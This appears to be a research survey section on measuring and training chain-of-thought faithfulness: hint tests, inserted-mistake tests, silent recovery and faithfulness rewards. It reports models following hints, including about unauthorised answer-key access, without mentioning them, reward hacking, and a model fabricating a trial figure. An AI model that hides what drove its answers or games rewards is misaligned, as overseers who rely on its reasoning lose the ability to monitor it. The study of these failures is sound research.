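In a hint test, researchers add a hint to the prompt. Only when the hint changes the model's answer do they know at least one thing that influenced it, and they can then check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. A robust model ignores most misleading hints, which leaves few answers to score, and those few may be unusual. Tests that insert a mistake into the reasoning have a similar problem, since a model that notices the mistake and recovers can score as unfaithful.

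### How the hint test works

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, give the example of a question about which culture, once known as the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash. The right answer is Mississippian. The test has four steps:

1. Researchers ask the question without a hint and record the model's answer.
2. They ask it again with a hint towards another option, such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is B", where B is Hohokam.
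3. They keep the case only if the model switches to the hinted option.
4. A judge, usually another language model, reads the reasoning behind the new answer and decides whether it acknowledges the hint.

The score is the share of switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint. In one response, the model wrote that Mississippian seemed to fit best but that it should respect the professor's choice, which counts as an acknowledgement. In another, it wrote that the Hohokam were known for maize and squash, and never mentioned the professor.

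The test goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023). According to Young, the paper added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert or solved examples whose answers followed a positional pattern. The models' answers shifted towards the bias, but their reasoning didn't mention it. Newer models trained to reason at length acknowledge such cues more often. Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the professor in 59% of switched answers, compared with 7% for a non-reasoning model built on the same base.

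Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) ran the best-known version in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 six kinds of hint on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. According to Young, Claude acknowledged the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, point out that Chen and colleagues selected only cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer after the hint was added. The two percentages therefore don't measure how often the hints changed the models' answers.

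### Why resisting hints can lower the score

Suppose researchers give two models the same 1,000 questions with misleading hints. The numbers here are invented.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers changed to the hinted option | 400 | 20 |
| Changed answers whose reasoning mentions the hint | 240 | 8 |
| Hint-test score | 60% | 40% |
| Changed answers with no mention of the hint | 160 | 12 |
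| Share of all questions with unmentioned influence | 16% | 1.2% |

Model A scores better, but its users are 13 times as likely to get an answer that a hint changed without the model mentioning it. The hint test measures only $m$, the share of hint-following answers in which the model mentions the hint. The rate of unmentioned influence is $f(1-m)$, where $f$ is the share of questions on which the model follows the hint.

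Model B's score is also very imprecise. With 8 mentions in 20 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 61%, so its true score may be as high as Model A's. Measuring it as precisely as Model A's would take around 400 changed answers, which would require 20,000 questions at the rate hints change Model B's answers.

Some of Model B's 20 changes may not be due to the hint. Chua and Evans found that models switch about 1% to 5% of their answers because of randomness or small differences in the prompt. If 10 of Model B's 20 changes were random in this way, it mentioned the hint in 8 of the 10 changes the hint caused, or 80%. Removing 10 random changes from Model A's 400 would raise its score by less than two points. Chua and Evans limited this problem by choosing cues that switched more answers than chance did, typically 10% to 30% for the reasoning models. This makes the measurement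 less noisy, but the test then works best on models that are easy to mislead.

A third problem is that making a model more robust can change which cases the score counts. Suppose Model A's developers train it to reject misleading hints that it has noticed. In 230 of the 240 cases where it used to mention the hint and follow it, it now mentions the hint and keeps its own answer, so those cases drop out of the score. Only 10 of the remaining 170 changed answers mention the hint, so the score falls from 60% to 6%. Yet the model is more robust and no less open, since the number of answers with unmentioned influence is still 160.

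The formula doesn't force this, because $m$ can take any value however often a model follows hints. In this respect the hint test is better than the early-answering test, where high accuracy alone can guarantee a low score. If training mainly protected the model from hints it never mentions, the score would rise. But a model can probably reject a hint more easily once it has written about it, in which case the score will tend to fall as robustness improves.

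Pan and Pan measured a similar selection effect in tests that score only correct answers. They gave models arithmetic problems, edited the reasoning, and checked whether the answer changed as it should. On 1,000 problems, a model called GLM-5.3 scored 7.4 percentage points higher when they counted only the problems it had originally answered correctly. For any such filter, the gap between the filtered and unfiltered scores is

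$$\Delta = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A, C)}{P(C=1)},$$

where $A$ is 1 if the model passes the test on a problem and 0 otherwise, $C$ is 1 if the problem survives the filter, and Cov is their covariance, which is positive when the two tend to occur together. Pan and Pan advise evaluators to score every case where possible and to report which cases they scored. The first half of this advice is hard to apply to hint tests, because a model that ignored the hint has no change of answer to explain. The second half is easy to follow. Anyone who knows both $f$ and $m$ can work out the rate of unmentioned influence.

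A model could score 100% by claiming that every hint had influenced it, whether or not it had. Chua and Evans therefore also measured precision, the share of acknowledgements that come from answers the hint changed. The reasoning models still did better than the others on a score that combined precision with the usual acknowledgement rate.

### Twelve open-weight models

Young's study has enough detail to apply this correction to real models. It used 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint as Chen and colleagues, and every hint pointed to a wrong answer. Across 12 models, that is 5,976 attempts for each kind of hint. The last column below is calculated from Young's counts.

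| Hint | Answers changed | Changed answers that acknowledge the hint | Attempts with unacknowledged influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 7.0% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 15.7% |
| A tag in the prompt gives this as the answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 7.7% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 10.6% |
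| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access to the key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 11.1% |

The sixth hint moved the target option to the top of the list. It changed only 186 answers, and Young left it out of the scores because it adds no text that the reasoning could mention.

The hint about an earlier conversation produced the least unacknowledged influence of the five because it rarely worked, although it is the most worrying by the usual score. The hint about unauthorised access produced more unacknowledged influence than three of the other four, even though models were most open about it and it is the least worrying by that score.

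Scores also differed widely between models, but the logarithm of the number of parameters a model uses for each word explained only 7% of the variation ($R^2 = 0.07$). For example, OLMo-3.1-32B-Think and QwQ-32B both have 32 billion parameters but scored 81.0% and 56.3%.

The models also varied in how often they followed hints. Of the twelve, the table shows the four that followed hints most often and the four that followed them least. Its last column multiplies the follow rate by the share of changed answers that don't acknowledge the hint. This product is approximate because the follow rates average over all six hints, while the scores cover five.

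| Model | Followed the hint | Acknowledged it | Unacknowledged influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 44.6% | 68.3% | about 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 74.8% | about 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 36.8% | 56.3% | about 16% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 34.0% | 81.0% | about 6% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 26.3% | 56.9% | about 11% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 24.9% | 60.9% | about 10% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 22.4% | 39.7% | about 14% |
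| MiniMax-M2.5 | 20.2% | 73.1% | about 5% |

Seed-1.6-Flash has the worst score of all 12 models, almost 29 points below Qwen3.5-27B. But it followed hints half as often, so the two models have about the same rate of unacknowledged influence. The four most easily influenced models average 70% and the four least easily influenced 58%, as we would expect if robustness lowers the score. These eight models differ in many other ways, however, so the comparison can't establish this. MiniMax-M2.5 is also an exception, since it is the hardest to influence but fairly often acknowledges the hints it follows.

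Scores from different studies are not comparable. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in Chen and colleagues' study. Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, that the model may have been updated, and that the judges applied different standards. Differences between judges also affect comparisons within a single study.

### Mistakes inserted into the reasoning

Lanham and colleagues introduced the inserted-mistake test alongside early answering. They took a chain of thought, had a language model rewrite one sentence to contain a mistake, and deleted everything after it. The tested model then continued from the mistake and gave an answer. They took an unchanged answer as a sign of post-hoc reasoning.

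In their example, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those people own at least four. The question is what share of the population owns at least four, and the right answer is 7.2%. The inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%. The model then calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. The test counts this as faithful because the answer changed. But 7.2% is slightly closer to 6% than 4.67% is. If the model had picked the closest option, the test would have counted its answer as unchanged, although its reasoning had followed the mistake.

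The results were close to those from early answering. The score, again the area over the curve, was 0.52 on algebra problems and 0.07 on easy science questions, and the eight tasks ranked in almost the same order. Lanham and colleagues also estimated that at least 80% of the inserted mistakes were plausible. In some of the remaining cases, the model may have had no mistake to follow.

The limits derived for the early-answering test also apply here if accuracy after the mistake replaces accuracy without reasoning. The score therefore depends on accuracy by construction, and a highly accurate model that always recovers from the mistake must score near zero, whatever it writes when it recovers.

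### Silent and stated recovery

It matters whether a model that recovers from an inserted mistake writes down the correction. In the triangle example, suppose someone inserts the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" into the reasoning. One model continues, "That sum is wrong, it should be 30", and answers 30. Another continues, "So the perimeter is 30 cm". Both recover, but only the first explains its answer. The second leaves the false step uncorrected, so its answer doesn't follow from its written reasoning.

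Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, separated faithful from unfaithful recoveries by hand. They changed a number in correct solutions to maths word problems, let the model continue, and read what it wrote. They counted a recovery as faithful if the model pointed out the error, redid the calculation or stated the corrected value straight after the error, and as unfaithful if the right answer appeared without any of these. The table gives their results for GSM8K problems in which the number was raised by 1. The models are now old, but the comparison shows how much the results depend on the scoring rule.

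| Model | Wrong final answer | Faithful recovery | Unfaithful recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 21% | 51% | 28% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 32% | 3% | 65% |
| Llama 3 70B | 68% | 3% | 29% |

Most of GPT-4's recoveries were visible in the text, while almost none of the other two models' were. A test that only checks whether the answer changes would still rank GPT-4 as the least faithful and Llama 3 as the most. When the error was +101 instead of +1, GPT-4 recovered in 98% of cases, and faithful recoveries rose to 81%. Its answer-change score would have fallen almost to zero, even though it had become more open about correcting errors.

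Training models to reason can produce the same pattern. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) corrupted one step in solutions that had led to a right answer and made the model continue. On MMLU questions, Llama-3.1-8B then gave a wrong answer 62.8% of the time and Gemma-2-9B 22.3%, compared with 2.7% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on reasoning. If faithfulness were scored by how often the answer changes, the reasoning model would be by far the least faithful. The comparison is rough, because Jia and Mu kept only the reasoning model's longer solutions. The results also depended heavily on difficulty. When they altered numbers in Gemma's reasoning, errors carried through to the answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K and 64.5% on a harder arithmetic task.

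Researchers can't tell silent recovery from stated recovery by looking only at the final answer or its probability. Someone has to read what the model writes after the inserted mistake. If researchers ask for the answer immediately, the model has nowhere to state a correction. Searching for words such as "wait" and "actually" isn't enough. Jia and Mu tried this first and found that the search mistook words in the inserted text for corrections by the model.

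Language-model judges can read the continuation, but their labels depend heavily on their instructions. Jia and Mu had a judge classify the same 15,336 recoveries by Gemma under four sets of instructions, and the share it labelled silent ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. Two human annotators were much more consistent, giving the same label to 97.4% of 500 cases, although that sample also included wrong answers. They often labelled a recovery silent where the main judge had found a stated correction. So people can apply the distinction consistently, but a percentage from an automatic judge means little without the judge's exact instructions.

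It is also unclear how often silent recovery happens when nobody inserts a mistake. A model that ignores a false step written by someone else might still depend on the steps it writes itself. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for cases in which a model silently corrects its own error, and found them only where the model had probably seen the question in training. Yee and colleagues found a few natural cases in which GPT-4 tried to skip steps in a similar way. The inserted-mistake test may therefore exaggerate how often ordinary reasoning contains silent corrections.

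### Reasoning that uses a hint without mentioning it

Zaman and Srivastava object to the hint test for a different reason. They argue that reasoning can omit the hint and still drive the answer, which would make it faithful in an important sense. Their main experiments used three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In the cases where the hint changed a model's answer, the reasoning omitted the hint at least 80% of the time.

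Two tests support their finding that other measures count many of these chains as faithful. One replaced the whole chain with an ellipsis, which changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings and 60% in one. The other trained the model to forget a single reasoning step and checked whether its answer changed. For the smallest model, at least half of the chains contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten. But both tests measure whether the answer depends on the reasoning, so they can't show that the reasoning is a true account of the model's choice.

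Zaman and Srivastava then sampled many chains for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ chains would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this chance rose to nearly 90% for one model with 16 chains. They take this as evidence that a single chain is often incomplete, since extra chains wouldn't help if the model could never acknowledge the hint. When the hint was in metadata or marked by black squares next to the answer, extra chains made little difference for these three models.

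If each chain had the same independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 chains would produce at least one mention 90% of the time. Most users read only one chain, so they would see no mention 87% of the time. The rising curve shows that the model sometimes mentions the hint, but it doesn't show that the other chains are honest summaries that leave out a detail.

Their best evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, which splits the effect of a hint into a part that passes through the reasoning and a part that doesn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives the hinted answer a probability of 0.10 when it sees the plain question and the reasoning it wrote for that question. Researchers then keep the plain question but swap in the reasoning the model wrote after seeing the hint. This raises the probability to 0.45, so the indirect effect, through the reasoning, is 0.35.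 If they instead keep the original reasoning and add the hint to the question, the probability rises to 0.30, so the direct effect is 0.20.

Zaman and Srivastava found that professor hints had an indirect effect clearly different from zero in all three models on all three datasets, even though the reasoning didn't mention the hint. This effect was sometimes larger than the direct effect. This is good evidence against the idea that the hint determines the answer and such reasoning is only added afterward. The results for a larger reasoning model, Qwen-3-32B, were more mixed, and with metadata hints its reasoning made the hinted answer less likely.

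But we would also expect an indirect effect from rationalisation. A model might read the professor's opinion, write a one-sided argument for that option, and then base its answer on that argument. The reader would still not know why the argument was one-sided, and would probably trust it less if they knew that a stray remark had prompted it. Young similarly argues that monitoring reasoning for safety gives "a false sense of security" if the reasoning omits what influences the model.

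Zaman and Srivastava accept part of this reply. They call the hint test a useful measure of whether a model reports a known influence, but object to treating it as a measure of faithfulness as a whole. They also acknowledge that their automatic judge detected mentions poorly, with 36% precision and 31% recall. Their results from the ellipsis and forgetting tests held up when they kept only chains with no words from the hint.

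How much an omission misleads people also depends on which text they read. Reasoning models often write a long private chain of reasoning, then a short answer for the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) used keywords to look for the hint in both texts across 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced the answer. In 55.4% of cases, the private reasoning mentioned the hint but the visible answer didn't, and in another 11.8% neither mentioned it. A developer who reads the private reasoning would find the hint mentioned in almost 88% of cases, while a user who sees only the answer would find it mentioned in about 33%.

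## Rewarding faithful reasoning in training and what it does to accuracy

A model can score badly on an early-answering or hint test because of how the test works. Developers can try to raise such scores through training, but this risks lowering accuracy, as happened in the first attempts. Some newer methods improve both faithfulness and accuracy over the starting model, although their definitions of faithfulness differ.

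### Early attempts

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) had a model break each question into subquestions. In one version, the model writes and answers the subquestions in a single text. In the other, called factored decomposition, it answers each subquestion in a separate context, then uses the results to answer the original question. Because the model can't see the original question while answering a subquestion, it is less able to bias that answer towards the conclusion it was already likely to reach.

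On four question-answering tasks, factored decomposition produced the most faithful reasoning and the lowest accuracy. Ordinary chain of thought was the least faithful and the most accurate, and decomposition within a single text fell in between on both measures. Some of the gain in faithfulness may result from the structure of the method, since a model that must build its answer from separate sub-answers will tend to change its answer when they change. The experiments used only one model.

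Tanneru and colleagues (2024), in *On the Difficulty of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to make a model's reasoning more faithful through examples in the prompt, fine-tuning, and activation editing, which alters the model's internal activity as it writes. For activation editing, they trained simple classifiers to distinguish faithful from unfaithful reasoning based on the activity of individual attention heads, the components that carry information between words. They then shifted the activity of the most informative heads in the direction the classifiers linked with faithfulness. All three approaches had limited success, with slight gains in controlled settings. A related version of the paper, *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), judged its methods by how well they balanced accuracy against faithfulness.

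### Rewarding reasoning that other models can finish

A more recent method, REMUL, comes from Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*. It rests on the idea that reasoning is more likely to be faithful if other models can follow it to the same conclusion. Training works like this:

1. The model in training, called the speaker, writes a chain of thought and an answer.
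2. The software cuts the chain after 25%, 50% and 75% of its lines.
3. Three other models, the listeners, each continue from each cut and give their own answer. They never see the speaker's final answer.
4. The speaker earns a point whenever a listener reaches its answer.

If $a$ is the speaker's answer and $a_{ij}$ is the answer of listener $i$ after cut $j$, the reward is

$$r_{\text{match}} = \sum_{i=1}^{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3}\mathbf{1}[a_{ij}=a].$$

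The speaker makes five attempts at each question, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. This formula doesn't include the correct answer, so a clear argument for a wrong answer can earn all 9 points.

Sivakumaran and colleagues tried two ways of bringing correctness back in. The first was to add it to the reward. With $g$ as the correct answer,

$$r_{\text{sum}} = r_{\text{match}} + 3\cdot\mathbf{1}[a=g].$$

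The second, which they adopted for REMUL, was to train in two stages. The speaker first learns from $r_{\text{match}}$ alone. It then learns from correct answers by ordinary fine-tuning of a small set of extra parameters, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t\in A}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $x$ is the question, $y_t$ is the word or word fragment at position $t$, and $A$ contains only the positions of the final answer. This stage doesn't train the model to write any particular reasoning.

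They trained two 14-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning-plus, on 1,250 questions and tested them on four other sets of reasoning problems. The table shows the average percentage-point change from the original model. "Hint mentions" is the hint-test score.

| Reward or method | Qwen3 accuracy | Qwen3 hint mentions | Phi-4 accuracy | Phi-4 hint mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listener agreement only | −3.2 | +4.1 | −2.2 | +3.7 |
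| Correctness only | +2.8 | −2.3 | +3.1 | −1.4 |
| Sum of the two | −1.5 | −2.2 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| REMUL (two stages) | +1.8 | +2.5 | +1.5 | +2.5 |
| Hint mentions only | −4.9 | +12.6 | −4.2 | +9.0 |

The first two rows show a training trade-off in both directions. The model trained on the sum of the agreement and correctness rewards did worse than the untrained model on every measure. During training, the agreement reward rose more slowly than it did when used alone, and the correctness reward hardly rose at all.

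Sivakumaran and colleagues describe the sum as rewarding the two goals equally, but agreement is worth up to 9 points and correctness only 3. An attempt that leads all nine continuations to the same wrong answer therefore earns 9 points, while one that gives the right answer and leads five of the nine to it earns 8. The two goals may well conflict, but a sum with these weights would have worked poorly even if they didn't.

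REMUL improved both accuracy and faithfulness compared with the untrained model. It didn't remove the trade-off between them, because it was less accurate than correctness-only training and produced fewer hint mentions than agreement-only training. The untrained model had room to improve on both, but the trained models still have to give up some of one for more of the other. It is also unclear how much the first stage contributes to accuracy, because the answer-only stage was not tested on an untrained model.

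That second stage could improve accuracy while making the model's answers less consistent with its reasoning, because the loss trains the model to write the right answer even when its reasoning supports a wrong one. The evaluation would not have detected this because it didn't measure consistency.

### How much of REMUL's gain is faithfulness

Listener agreement is closer to legibility than to faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. A model could choose its answer by a shortcut, write a clean argument for it, and collect the full reward, while a model that honestly described a strange way of reaching its answer would probably get less. Listeners may also agree because of what they already know, not because of the reasoning. Subtracting how often they reach the same answer without seeing the speaker's reasoning would help separate these two sources of agreement.

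The trained model's reasoning became easier to read. On Emmons and colleagues' legibility scale, converted to a maximum of 100, agreement-only training raised Qwen3's average from 93.2 to 94.7, while correctness-only training lowered it to 91.1. REMUL's chains were also shorter on three of the four benchmarks and contained fewer phrases such as "Wait" and "Hold on". This helps readers, but if the model still considers and rejects other answers internally, a shorter chain with fewer of these phrases describes less of what it did.

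Sivakumaran and colleagues reasonably reply that the gains carried over to tests they hadn't trained on. They gave Qwen3 an early-answering test and an inserted-mistake test and calculated the area over the curve (AOC) for each. Agreement-only training raised the early-answering AOC from 0.429 to 0.483 and the inserted-mistake AOC from 0.697 to 0.739. Training on hint mentions lowered them to 0.389 and 0.672, so a model can evidently learn to mention hints without relying more on its reasoning.

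The early-answering result is also evidence against an obvious way to cheat, since a speaker could earn the full reward by stating its answer in the first few lines, where every listener would see it. If the speaker had done this, it would have given the same answer when its reasoning was cut off early, and its AOC should have fallen.

But these AOC scores depend partly on accuracy. They count correct answers after each cut, whereas the original test counts unchanged ones, so a model that gets worse at answering can look more faithful. Agreement-only training lowered accuracy and raised the AOC, and correctness-only training did the opposite, as this dependence would predict. However, REMUL raised both and hint-only training lowered both, so accuracy can't explain all of the changes in AOC.

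The published values are also hard to reconstruct. On ZebraLogicBench, a set of logic puzzles, the untrained Qwen3 was 32.6% accurate with its full reasoning, and its early-answering AOC was 0.520. If the AOC is 1 minus the average accuracy, the model was right 48% of the time with its reasoning cut short, which is more often than with its full reasoning. More likely, the calculation divides by final accuracy or leaves out some questions.

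The hint results are less impressive as counts than as percentages. One benchmark, a multiple-choice subset of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, has only 120 questions. The untrained Qwen3 changed its answer on 60 of these and mentioned the hint in 34 of those cases (56.7%). It mentioned the hint in 34 of 55 cases (61.8%) after agreement-only training and in 35 of 59 (59.3%) after REMUL, so the score rose with at most one extra mention. REMUL raised accuracy on this benchmark by 2.0 points, or two to three questions, compared with a standard error of about 4 points.

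Results on ZebraLogicBench are firmer because it has 3,259 questions. Agreement-only training lowered Qwen3's accuracy there from 32.6% to 28.9%, and REMUL raised it to 35.7%. Both changes are larger than chance would easily produce. Across all four benchmarks, the model changed its answer without mentioning the hint on 466 of 3,831 questions (12.2%) after REMUL, down from 505 (13.2%). The method seems to have reduced the hints' unacknowledged influence, but only slightly.

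Even this 2.5-point gain may have another cause. The hint was the user's stated opinion, and it always named the correct answer. After REMUL, the share of questions on which Qwen3 changed its answer to match the hint rose from 38.6% to 41.8%, while the share on which it changed its answer at all stayed at about 49%. The hinted option's share of all changes therefore rose from roughly 79% to 86%. If a model mentions the hint mainly when it follows it, that shift would raise the score by more than 2.5 points, even if the model were no more open about using the hint. This is only a suspicion, because the paper gives two different accounts of which questions the 38.6% and 41.8% come from.

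The method for detecting mentions is also a weakness. The software searched for phrases such as "You think", "I agree" and "Hint" anywhere in the reasoning. A chain that dismissed the hint and then followed it without explaining why would have counted as acknowledging it.

### Rewarding claims that documents support

Training can also reward agreement with documents. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter medical model that searches clinical guidelines, research abstracts and a database of medical facts. The model summarizes the evidence, citing a retrieved document for each claim, and then gives an answer. This approach mainly concerns source faithfulness. Chen, Zhang and Cai say that their reward can enforce grounding in evidence but can't ensure that the evidence determined the answer.

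Researchers first fine-tuned a model on good examples and then applied reinforcement learning with different rewards. They defined the fabrication rate as the share of claims in a summary that lack a citation or that the cited documents don't support.

| Training | Accuracy | Fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on examples only | 69.6% | 16.5% |
| Then rewarding correct answers only | 74.6% | 31.8% |
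| Then the full reward, with a faithfulness gate | 75.1% | 4.7% |

Rewarding only correct answers made the model more accurate but nearly doubled its fabrication rate. That rate includes true statements that the model remembered and didn't cite, but some of the remembered statements were wrong in ways that could mislead a doctor. In one case, the model correctly recommended metformin and empagliflozin for a patient with diabetes and a previous heart attack. It justified this by stating that drugs of empagliflozin's type had cut major cardiovascular events by 38% in a trial. The trial found a 14% reduction in those events and a 38% reduction in cardiovascular deaths.

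After outcome-only training, factual support fell from 3.25 to 2.82, but the overall quality score still rose from 3.42 to 3.65 out of 5 because gains in correctness, relevance and consistency outweighed the decline.

The same pattern appeared when they repeated the training with a 14-billion-parameter model, where fabrication rose from 15.2% to 30.5% with outcome-only rewards and fell to 4.3% with the full reward. But it isn't universal. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained small reasoning models to answer questions about a given passage. Rewarding only correct answers cut the share of answers that were faithful to the passage from 90.1% to 81.8% in Qwen3-1.7B, with hardly any change in accuracy. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the same reward raised faithfulness from 66.2% to 77.3% and lowered accuracy from 44.9% to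 38.7%.

### Gates and sums

The full reward in MedAgent-R1 is

$$R = r_{\text{acc}}\cdot\mathbf{1}[r_{\text{faith}}>0] + 0.5\,r_{\text{faith}} + 0.2\,r_{\text{valid}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{concise}}.$$

Here $r_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The last two terms reward relevant searches and discourage unnecessary ones. To compute $r_{\text{faith}}$, a separate language model estimates the probability that each claim follows from a document it cites. If every claim scores above 0.7, $r_{\text{faith}}$ is the average of these probabilities. Otherwise it is −0.5, so well-supported claims can't make up for an invented one.

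The factor $\mathbf{1}[r_{\text{faith}}>0]$ is the gate. Without it, the formula is an ordinary sum, and the model gets credit for a correct answer whatever it writes in support. The table compares the formula with and without the gate, omitting the search terms and assuming that supported claims have an average probability of 0.9.

| Answer | Evidence summary | Sum | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | All claims supported | 1.45 | 1.45 |
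| Right | At least one unsupported claim | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Wrong | All claims supported | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Wrong | At least one unsupported claim | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The difference matters when the model can produce the right answer but hasn't found evidence for it. Under the sum, a right answer with an invented justification scores higher than a wrong answer with real evidence. Under the gate, the invented justification cancels the credit for being right, so the model has to find evidence to get that credit.

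The model's fabrication rate was 28.5% with neither the gate nor the faithfulness term, 12.8% with the summed reward but no gate, and 4.7% with the gate. Accuracy was between 74.8% and 75.1% in all three cases. The gate therefore made the model more faithful, but it can't be why accuracy held up, since the same happened with the summed reward alone.

When Chen, Zhang and Cai raised the weight on $r_{\text{faith}}$ from 0.5 to 1.0, accuracy fell by about a point and the model began to hedge. Even a strict gate checks only the claims that the model writes, so the model could in principle write a few safe, well-supported sentences and still take its answer from memory.

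Nie and colleagues reverse the condition, giving credit for faithful steps only when the answer is right. A wrong answer earns −1 for the whole chain. When the answer is right, each sentence earns 1 if the passage supports it and −1 if it doesn't. They also cut a chain at its first unsupported sentence and have the model continue from there, so that training can compare two continuations of the same supported opening.

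With Qwen3-1.7B, this method raised faithfulness from 90.1% to 91.5% and accuracy from 69.3% to 73.7%. It needed an extra penalty because a model can earn rewards by adding sentences that the passage supports but that contribute nothing to the answer.

Simply adding a faithfulness reward to the reward for correct answers can also work if the faithfulness reward is small and introduced late. In *Beyond Correctness*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained a model that searches for documents, and rewarded it for using its search results in its reasoning. They gave this reward a weight of 0.05, compared with 1 for a correct answer, and introduced it gradually after the first pass through the training data. The share of exactly correct answers, averaged over seven datasets, rose from 43.1% to 44.7%. When they applied the reward from the start, accuracy reached only 43.3%.

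Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower figure to reward hacking, meaning that the model learned to satisfy the reward without doing what its designers wanted. But the early reward also raised the faithfulness score to 0.766, compared with 0.697 for the late one and 0.608 for the original model. Both versions beat the original on both measures, but choosing between them means giving up some accuracy or some faithfulness. Unlike the late reward, REMUL's sum included agreement from the first step, with up to three times the weight of correctness.

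### Why evidence may help accuracy

Documents contain information about which answer is right, and rewarding claims that they support encourages the model to look for that information and use it. Rewarding listener agreement adds no such information, since the listeners work from the question, the speaker's text and their own knowledge. They may also share the speaker's misconceptions, because models learn from much of the same text, so a common mistake could be easier to agree on than an unusual correct answer.

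The tasks differ as well. Nie and colleagues give the model a passage that contains the information it needs to answer, so staying close to the passage and answering correctly are nearly the same thing. REMUL's benchmarks mostly require the model to work out steps it cannot look up. Liu, Zhang and Lei improved faithfulness on competition maths without reducing accuracy, but the improvement was very small.

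If this explanation is right, the benefit should disappear when the documents are bad. Chen, Zhang and Cai tested this by replacing everything their models retrieved with documents from unrelated questions and, separately, with empty results.

| Training | Normal documents | Unrelated documents | No documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on examples only | 69.6% | 61.3% | 57.9% |
| Correct answers only | 74.6% | 69.4% | 67.8% |
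| Full reward with gate | 75.1% | 58.5% | 54.6% |

The model trained only on correct answers lost about 5 points with unrelated documents, which suggests that it had been answering mostly from memory. The gated model lost about 17 points. These drops are approximate because the figures for normal documents match the averages on the full benchmarks, while the others come from an 800-question sample. The difference between the models is still large.

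Chen, Zhang and Cai present this as evidence that the gated model really uses what it retrieves. It is good evidence of that, but it also shows a loss of robustness. With unrelated documents, the gated model was 11 points less accurate than the model trained only on correct answers, and slightly less accurate than the model with no reinforcement learning. The faithfulness gate did not reduce accuracy when the search tool worked, but it would reduce it a lot if the tool often failed. When the documents are useless, the model might do better to admit that it has no support and then answer from memory with a warning. It gets no credit for that under either accuracy or the gated reward.

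### When a score becomes a reward

In *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should train models much more widely for self-consistency. They use the term to mean that a model's responses to related inputs fit together, not the majority vote that Mehta tested under the same name. They favor this training because many failures can't be seen in a single response. For example, a model that adopts each user's opinion can give two answers that each look sensible but contradict each other.

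They define a function $\phi$ that is 0 when a set of responses is consistent and −1 when it isn't, and add it to the usual training objective $\mathcal{L}$, which here is something to maximise:

$$\max_\theta\;\bigl[\mathcal{L}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\phi]\bigr].$$

Here, $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $\lambda$ is the weight given to consistency, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the model's possible responses. Pres and colleagues also consider a hard constraint, which selects the best model among those that meet the consistency requirement. Choosing between the weighted objective and the hard constraint is similar to choosing between a sum and a gate, although MedAgent-R1's gate applies to each response rather than to the model as a whole.

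Faithful reasoning is one of their cases. Suppose a model recommends refusing a loan and writes that the applicant's income was decisive. Training software can raise the income, keep everything else the same and run the model again. If the model still recommends refusal, its reasoning was inconsistent with its behaviour, and $\phi$ is −1.

When training rewards faithful reasoning, a model whose stated reason differs from its real one can improve in two ways. It can give its real reason, or it can start deciding by the reason it gives. Both make the explanation more faithful, but the second may make decisions less accurate if the model had been using relevant details that are hard to put into words. This can happen even if the score measures faithfulness correctly.

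Pres and colleagues accept that the effect on capability is an open question, but argue that a model able to explain itself reliably would be worth some loss of accuracy where people need to check its decisions. They also warn that a model could score well on consistency by giving vague or overly cautious responses that never contradict each other, so they propose continuing to reward helpful and specific answers as well. They concede that consistency between behaviour and explanations doesn't guarantee honesty, particularly if human judges reward explanations that merely sound convincing.

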